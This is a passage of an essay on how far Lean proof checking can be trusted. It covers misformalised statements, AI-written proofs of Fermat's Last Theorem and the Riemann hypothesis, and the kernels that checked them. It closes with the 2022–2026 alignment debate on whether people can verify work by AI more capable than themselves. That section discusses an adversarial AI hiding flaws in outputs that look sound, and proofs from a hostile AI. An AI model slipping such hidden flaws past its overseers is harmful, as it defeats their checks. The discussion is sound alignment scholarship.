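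Some problems were wrong before anyone translated them into Lean. One in ProverBench is to find the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Setting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, and the standard solution is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem swaps x and u in this solution. For n = 1 its formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, which makes the left side of the original equation 28 and the right side 40. The Lean version also leaves out the definition of u, so u can be any whole number.

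Such faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems that were impossible as stated, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too easy raise scores, and provers did worse on a corrected version of the ProofNet problem set than on the original. A set can contain both kinds of fault, so it is hard to detect either from an overall score.

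### Erdős problems with an easier reading

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Erdős's wording was sometimes ambiguous, and according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each problem. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library has Lean versions of many of the problems.

In November 2025 Harmonic's system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported the proof on the Lean community's forum. Buzzard replied that before everyone got too excited, somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was right. A few hours later Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two 1997 problem collections, and its proof did not seem to apply to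 the harder one, from a 1996 paper.

The problem starts with a list of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(3 − 1), 1/(4 − 1) and 1/(7 − 1) add up to at least 1. Here they add up to exactly 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power at most once. In the easier version the powers include the zeroth, so every base supplies a 1:

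1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

Each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, which is enough to reach every number. If we can already make every number up to S, an extra entry no larger than S + 1 extends the range without leaving a gap. The powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the condition on the fractions ensures that the powers for all the bases together add up to at least x − 1.

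That is the whole proof. The harder version doesn't allow the 1s, so the argument can't start. We can't make 5 or 6 from 3, 4, 7, 9 and so on, and showing that the gaps eventually stop is much harder.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation. But Bloom regarded the Lean statement as a correct version of a question Erdős had asked, and speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it in 1997. If so, spotting the mistake took someone who knew the earlier paper, because comparing the Lean code with the printed problem would not have revealed it.

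Problem 480 had a fault in the Lean version itself. It concerns an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1, and asks whether infinitely many pairs m and n satisfy

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 n).

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the Lean statement ruled out m = 0 when it should have ruled out n = 0. If n is 0, the left side is 0, and so is the right side, because dividing by zero gives 0 in Lean. Every m is then a solution, which makes the problem trivial. This mistake and a missing condition in problem 56 were discovered when AI systems worked on the problems. A prover that searches for any valid proof is good at finding such errors, so it can also test the statement.

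A surprisingly short proof is another clue that the statement may be wrong. Buzzard remarked that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions, and Aristotle's was very short. James Hanson objected that no theorem rules out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A short proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

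### Lean files for a different theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers that impressive in itself. OpenAI had never said that the Lean files covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of them were finished.

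The Lean code may state the corollary perfectly, so this need not be a misformalisation. The mistake would be the reader's, for assuming that Lean code accompanying a paper proves the claim in its title. Comparator can't prevent this, because the challenge file it receives states the corollary.

### When Mathlib lacks the definitions

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines because Lean and Mathlib already define whole numbers and powers. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, partly because Mathlib does not yet define the *cycle class map*, which the conjecture is about. Anyone checking that the statement is right has to check those lines too.

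Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions called *sporadic* groups. The file containing the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of most of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

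Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence by far for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it, because if the file defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and nobody could prove it.

This evidence covers only mistakes that make the statement false. The claim would still be true if the list included a group that didn't belong, and a much too broad definition could make it easy to prove. The Hodge conjecture lacks even this evidence because nobody has proved it.

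### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and released a written paper and a Lean proof. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page accompanying the Lean files, states the main theorem that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which the equations have no smooth solution that lasts forever with bounded energy. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

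The Lean proof supports the claim that the theorem is true. It supports the paper's argument only if it follows that argument, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that in places it doesn't.

They begin with a small experiment on a flawed written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it instead produced a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so the check did not reveal the error in the written one.

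Bastounis and colleagues then compare two parts of OpenAI's paper with the closest Lean code. Lemma 8.6 concerns the solution of an equation that contains a function F. The paper says that controlling the first m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to control the first m derivatives of the solution. The Lean version needs the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series of waves. Each wave has a pair of whole numbers k, and its contribution shrinks as k gets further from the origin, at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)³ in the paper and 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ in Lean. The number of pairs at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/r² and 1/r³, which are both finite. The paper's stronger bound therefore seems to be right, but Lean never checked it. The weaker bound is enough for the Lean proof because F has derivatives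 of every order.

In the other case, the Lean proof differs from the paper in both its bound and its argument. While showing that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds the effect of pressure in terms of the size of the difference between them. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and its proof avoids a result that the paper cites from elsewhere.

None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues accept is correct. Their case concerns only the written proof, and they don't claim to have found a mistake in it. In a news report on the dispute, Reed (2026) quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", and adding that they don't say it is correct. The words "proof error" in the headline are therefore misleading. Reed's article of 8 October left open whether OpenAI would revise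 the Lean files or defend them.

The gap still matters because a mathematician who borrows the bound in Lemma 8.6 for another proof can't rely on Lean for it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need ordinary peer review, and their examples support this. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form people can follow. This practice may make it more tempting to skip peer review.

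Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof appears to be eligible for the million-dollar prize, "but only by using a controversial loophole". The loophole is that the official problem allows an outside force, which OpenAI's theorem uses. A formal statement can match the official wording exactly and still not settle the question many people cared about.

### A limit on automatic translation

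Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is trivial provided that n exists.

The equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r doesn't exist. A faithful translator should therefore refuse to translate the remark. But Mathlib's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the result.

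Bastounis and colleagues prove that when the equations may have nine or more unknowns, no program can always determine whether such an n exists. This would remain true even if the program could look up, without error, whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no program can work out in general. They also show that more complicated definitions lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

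The theorem applies to a translator that must handle every possible text and always give the right answer. A translator may instead reply "I don't know" or ask the author to prove that n exists. A careful human editor would do the same, and most mathematics papers don't define numbers whose existence is unknown. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because F was well defined and the AI proved a weaker bound that was good enough.

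### Checking what a statement means

An expert can reduce the risk by reading the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom did this for a test of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures. Epoch AI says an AI pipeline translated the other 18 and Bloom checked each against the original problem. A model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, and comparator checks that it has kept to the agreed statement. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent.

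Expert review works best when the statement is short and rests on definitions that many people already use. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean forum, Joseph Myers noted that Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting files outside Mathlib, and argued that more of the definitions should move into Mathlib. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was paying for more or less that work, starting with supporting results about random graphs and planar graphs.

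Those supporting results can show whether a definition behaves as it should. Suppose someone defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself. Lean can confirm that 2 and 3 are prime under this definition and that 4 is not. But the definition also makes 1 prime, and testing individual numbers will reveal this mistake only if 1 is among them. Proving a well-known theorem from the definition is a stronger test. The theorem that every positive whole number has only one factorisation into primes, apart from the order, fails if 1 is prime, because 6 is then both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

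Another check is to have the statement written twice, preferably by people working independently, and prove that the two versions are equivalent. AI makes the proof much less work. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, Gross (2026) announced Lean translations of 1,276 theorem statements from a textbook written in Rocq, with proofs that they match the originals. The translations took about 60,000 lines and the proofs about 720,000. The proofs show that the translation added no mistakes, but any mistake in the Rocq version would also be in the Lean version. Two independent teams can also share a misunderstanding. If both had worked from Erdős's 1997 wording of problem 124, they would have agreed on the easier question.

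AI reviewers are cheaper than experts but have a poor record so far. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, since superseded, on 92 problems with known labels. It caught 91 percent of the faults, but about three quarters of the faults it reported were not real. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results, including Jack McCarthy, who examined a book for which Meta reported that 56 percent of the target statements were done. He could not find a statement without a fatal error.

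Many experts will read the formal statement of a famous conjecture, as they have with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. Timothy Chow pointed out in Rute's discussion that a lemma in an ordinary preprint is harder to check, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the written one. Elliot Glazer thought the best advice for such a referee was probably to consult a Lean expert. That advice is sound for one paper, but OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code at once, and by mid-November nobody had finished checking all the statements.

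## Accepting proofs of millions of lines, September to November 2026

Experts can read the formal statement of a famous theorem even when nobody can read its proof. Between September and November 2026, they read the statements of two theorems whose Lean proofs were each more than ten million lines long. One was Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists already believed, and the other was the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had known how to prove.

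### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the Fermat proof between 7 and 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, people gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. The agents followed a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Their main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more, but an earlier Lean proof by other people covers the *regular* primes, which include every odd prime below 37.

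The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which splits a proof into separate theorems. When it checks a theorem, it assumes that the other theorems cited in the proof are true. On the evening of 17 August it marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, but the check was not yet complete, because two theorems whose proofs cite each other would both pass even if they were false.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team next recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single Lean project. That build would have failed if any proof had used `sorry` or an extra axiom. Comparator confirmed that the final theorem matched the trusted statement, and nanoda also accepted the proof.

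The agents had also reviewed each other's statements during the run. One approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by working out a case that the first had only argued about. A badly chosen definition inside the proof would have wasted time, but it couldn't have weakened the result, because the project ends by deriving Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Readers who only want to know whether that theorem is true can therefore ignore the intermediate definitions and lemmas, but mathematicians who want to reuse parts of the proof have to read those parts. The proof contains only the special cases it needs of theorems by Wiles, Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, and the project's documentation includes a warning not to cite them as the general results.

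Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a project to formalise the same theorem, to look at the code. He ran it in a sandbox, in case it did something like delete his files, and soon ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, according to his blog, Xena, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Mathematicians could check the proof without understanding it, but few have a computer powerful enough to do so.

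Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9 percent sure of the theorem, and most number theorists were completely sure. He was excited because AI had formalised thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in 11 days. The same methods could expose gaps in other papers, some of which rely on results supposedly "known to the experts".

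### OpenAI's 722 papers

About 45 percent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

This fits the idea that Lean catches mistakes, but it is weak evidence. If Lean code made no difference and errors occurred at random, all three withdrawn papers would still lack Lean code about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). If the three papers shared one mistake, they count as a single case, and a single paper would lack Lean code 55% of the time.

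The two groups of papers may also differ in other ways. Results that are easy to formalise may be less likely to contain mistakes. If an attempt to formalise a paper had exposed an error, OpenAI could have corrected the paper or released it without the code, and comparing the published papers couldn't then show how useful Lean had been. A better test would be to have experts referee a random sample from each group.

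The kernel rejects a step if a wrong sign makes it invalid. This is a stronger reason to trust the Lean theorems than the three withdrawals are. However, the check covers only the theorem in the Lean file, and for about 38 of these papers that is not the main theorem.

Neal McBurnett, who followed the release closely, downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked them with his own tools. In *After the heroes* (2026), he reports that they were internally consistent and that he didn't understand any of them. Somebody still has to compare the formal statements with the papers.

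### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November Buzzard published four questions to ask before believing that Lean code, especially code written by AI, proves a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that formal statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

People have to answer the first question, but software can largely answer the other three. Buzzard stressed that for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

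Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, but no paper. The files contain about 17 million lines and no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026).

### Reading the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

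ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s can be a complex number a + bi, whose *real part* is a. Mathematicians extend ζ in a standard way to every complex number except 1, where it becomes infinite. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the *trivial zeros*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part ½. This would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

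Mathlib already had a formal version, a single line of Lean with five parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | Take any complex number s. |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | Assume that the zeta function is zero at s. |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Assume that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). |
| `s ≠ 1` | Assume that s is not 1. |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Then s has real part ½. |

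Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 when it divides natural numbers, but `s.re` is a real number, so here 1/2 means one half.

The second assumption excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the values of −2(n + 1) for n = 0, 1, 2, … Without it the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part isn't ½.

An exclusion that is too broad would be more dangerous than a missing one. If n could be any complex number, every s would have the form −2(n + 1), with n = −s/2 − 1, so the assumption would exclude every zero. The statement would then be true only because it applied to nothing, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. As written, the two exclusions remove only the trivial zeros and the number 1.

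The assumption `s ≠ 1` is there because of how Lean handles undefined values. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's version must have one. Mathlib's construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), which at s = 1 is 1/0, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The resulting value of zeta at 1 is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler, who built Mathlib's zeta function with Michael Stoll, first announced the statement without this assumption. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value there had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Since the value isn't 0, Lean can prove that the statements with and without the assumption are equivalent, but including it means readers don't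 need to know the value.

Reading this line is not enough if `riemannZeta` is defined incorrectly. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. This proof is a useful test of the definitions.

Another test came from Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention the zeta function. For every whole number n above 5,040, it requires the sum of the divisors of n to be less than

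e^γ × n × log log n.

The inequality fails at 5,040, whose divisors add up to 19,344, because the limit is about 19,237. It holds at 10,080, where the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an earlier formalisation, yields Robin's inequality, and that Comparator accepted the combined result. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's treatment of complex functions can read Robin's inequality instead.

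Alpöge's files contain four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis for ζ, and three concern *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of ζ that give information about primes with a particular remainder. The statements of all five come to about twenty lines. Here too, small details matter. One of the theorems covers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Consider the L-function that keeps only the odd numbers:

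1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero at s ≈ 9.06i, where 2ˢ = 1. This s has real part 0, so the theorem would have been false if it had allowed a real part of 0.

### Compiling and checking 17 million lines

Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This guards against a doctored copy of Mathlib in which `riemannZeta` might have been defined differently.

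To answer Buzzard's third question, volunteers wrote a challenge file that contains the five statements and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche, one of the two kernels with a proof of soundness, each used their own code to compare Alpöge's theorems with the challenge, and both found that the statements matched.

For the last question, Sutherland exported the proof as plain data, which can't run any code, in a file of 61.6 gigabytes. The kernels gave different kinds of answers:

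| Kernel | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | Whole export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Whole export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s, on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Whole export | Declined |

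A kernel *declines* a proof when it reaches something it can't handle and stops without accepting or rejecting the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 declined Alpöge's proof because they didn't support a *reflexive* inductive type in it. Members of a reflexive type can be built from a function that returns other members. An example is a tree in which each node has a separate branch for every natural number.

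The kernels that declined the proof signalled this with a different code from the one for a rejected proof. A rejection means that the kernel found a step that breaks its rules, while declining leaves open whether the proof is correct. A kernel that handled an unfamiliar type incorrectly might accept something false, so declining is safer. The newest con-leche supports the type and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the export. The lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 also failed, because it couldn't read the older core library that the proof used.

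On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same export. In a joint statement, the communities went through each of Buzzard's four questions and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

It lists the official kernel among those that had accepted the export. But Maier wrote that neither the official kernel's run on the whole export nor the last stage of Comparator had produced a verdict by the morning of 22 November. Even so, little room for doubt remains, because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately and several other kernels had accepted the export.

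Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. Both published their results in enough detail for others to repeat the checks. Without that detail, the checks would be a weak safeguard, because the proof also came from an Anthropic AI. Sutherland also gave digital fingerprints of the exported files, which reveal any change.

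### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A version meant to be easier to read has about 300,000 lines.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed every check the next day, including a full five-hour Comparator run in which all six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran Comparator with the sandbox and got the same result.

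The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib, so identical lines could have different meanings. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody had formally checked whether the two sets of statements were equivalent. He found that the main definitions were the same but some of the definitions they depend on had changed. This matters little for deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, since each proof passed its checks against its own version of Mathlib.

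The 76,000-line proof is only a little longer than Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, and their number is a poor measure of how deep the argument is.

### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

A week before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objected to how quickly people treated OpenAI's results as settled. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

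Friedman follows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes in treating deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, who accepts only what the argument forces them to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but someone who reads only Lean's result misses the dialogue and the chance to learn from it. Friedman takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can't cross a circle at three points. Anyone who tries to picture a line that does will soon be convinced, and will understand better why it can't.

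Still, believing Lean is different from taking an expert's word. Sutherland published the export and the commands for checking it, so someone with a 64-thread machine and 50 gigabytes of memory can build con-leche in about two minutes and check the Riemann proof in under four. They must still trust the people who wrote the software, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland's report of the result.

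Mathematicians also relied on authority long before Lean. When Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Buzzard was a graduate student. He found the first of Wiles's three lectures incomprehensible and skipped the other two. People in his position had to rely on the few experts who were checking the proof, and nobody could have repeated their work in an afternoon. Two months into the check, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

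Friedman is right that a verdict can't replace the experience of working through a proof. That is a good reason to study the Riemann proof, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Number theorists understood why Fermat's Last Theorem was true long before Claude formalised it, but they became certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they understood why. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

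Alpöge's note contains only fragments of the argument. According to Maier, the proof derives from Stepanov's method, which uses polynomials with many repeated zeros to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. He admits he has not mastered large parts of the proof.

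He also wrote that a version in ordinary language ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, which is still more than anyone is likely to read.

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful even to mathematicians who don't understand the new proof. Thousands of published results assume it, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Results that assume the hypothesis for wider families of L-functions are still conditional. To extend the proof to those families, somebody would probably have to work out which of its ideas apply to them.

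De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that an argument isn't a proof unless people can share it, make sense of it and gain understanding from it. Their view is close to Tymoczko's complaint about the four-colour theorem. Oddly, it implies that the same Lean files could become a proof later, unchanged, once enough people had understood them. It seems clearer to accept that the files prove the theorem and to say separately that they explain very little.

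By contrast, people could read Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis but had no quick way to establish that it was right. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, which Masullo wrote without AI, on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

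Terence Tao had argued that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", his term for work such as explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. Rubinstein has started this work for the Riemann hypothesis. His working guide, written with help from three AI systems, grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. Rubinstein proves the two estimates from published theorems and works through the simplest case in full. But he has only reduced the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, and the guide doesn't yet prove any of them.

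## How far cheap checks can reach: the dispute from 2022 to 2026

If a computer verified an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could rely on the result without understanding the proof. Since 2022, researchers who worry about AI systems more capable than people have argued over whether people could rely on such systems' other work in the same way, including plans, software and especially *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. They mostly agree about proofs, but disagree about how much else people can check and whether that would be enough.

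### Finding and checking

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an advanced AI's contributions to alignment research. He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in practical research, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A referee can review a paper in far less time than its authors spent on it, and a customer can tell that a program is useful without being able to write one.

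John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people get this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition, so they aren't evidence that checking is easy in general. As a counterexample, he pointed out that no method can determine for every program whether it *halts*, or eventually stops, even though it is easy to write one that does, such as a program that prints "hello".

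One reply was that customers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that looks for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The customer can refuse it and ask for something simpler. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can ask for a bigger pile instead of measuring one of 6.0000001 inches. Pratt's method for primes also requires the proposer to make the answer checkable, since a number without a certificate fails the check even if it is prime.

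Another commenter pointed out that the example compares two different tasks. When finding and checking concern the same question, checking never has to be harder than finding. If some program can find a proof whenever one exists, a checker can ignore the submitted proof and run that program.

Wentworth's better argument was that a customer can reject programs that look doubtful, but an adversary will search for one that looks fine and isn't. His critic answered that people can usually recognise such a trick once somebody points it out. There are contests for writing C programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and the critic found that even lay readers could quickly understand the winning tricks after an explanation. If people still disagree about whether a program has a security hole, somebody can settle it by breaking in.

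Wentworth replied that nobody would notice tricks that are too hard to explain, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. But if such tricks were common, there should also be many that experts can recognise only after ten or a hundred hours of work, and people can look for those. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two proof checkers, but Gopinathan reduced it within three days to a short proof of `False` that anyone could test. This is only one case, and a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract attention.

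### Choosing a fridge

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) suggested that his underlying disagreement with Christiano is about whether checking is easy. He wrote that most of the goods in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known to look for them. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same to happen when people hand alignment research to AI.

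He gave several examples of things he couldn't check:

- Which fridge is best for him, given what he values in the long run.
- Whether he did his part correctly, if 100 people each build one component of a product and it fails.
- Whether a contractor's C code does what he wants and has no security holes. He thinks that stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code.

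Some readers doubted that Christiano believes checking is generally easy. One argued that he needs only the weaker claim that checking is easier than finding. A buyer who can't spot a fridge's hidden flaws, for example, would have even more trouble building a better fridge.

Another reader's point seems more useful. Difficult problems in complexity theory have exact definitions, and a computer may just need too long to solve them. But nobody can specify what the best fridge for Wentworth would be, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

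With enough work, people can sometimes develop a check where none exists. Cryptographers spent decades learning what kinds of attack a cipher has to withstand. One participant in an earlier round of this debate guessed that it then took about a tenth as much effort to design AES, the standard cipher. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure.

### Plans that people can't check

Yudkowsky's argument is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks somebody would have to use AI for a *pivotal act*, a single action drastic enough to stop others from building a dangerous system. He argues that people couldn't check a plan for one:

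1. The AI is useful because it considers options that people would miss and uses facts they don't know.
2. Its plan works through its effects on the world, which people only partly understand.
3. People therefore can't work out what the plan would do by examining it.
4. If they could foresee all its effects, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field, and too weak to produce a plan that powerful.

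He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because that depends on physics nobody had discovered.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can check work by an AI more capable than they are, without foreseeing or understanding everything about it.

This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, though, because a plan has to have good effects, and Lean can only check whether a proof is valid. Lean could be used to check a plan only if somebody first stated a theorem that guarantees those effects. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* follows a conversation that begins with an AI that only answers questions and narrows it down to one that only reports whether theorems are provable. Christiano's 2010 proposal for getting proofs from a hostile AI was similar.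 Restricting the output like this removes many ways for an AI to do harm, but people still have to think of a theorem that would help.

Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether a pivotal act is needed. He expects AI to reduce the danger gradually, by contributing to alignment research and producing convincing evidence of the risks. People could check these contributions one at a time and learn from the failures. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, and that there is probably no reward they could safely let an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximise.

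### Automating the checkable research first

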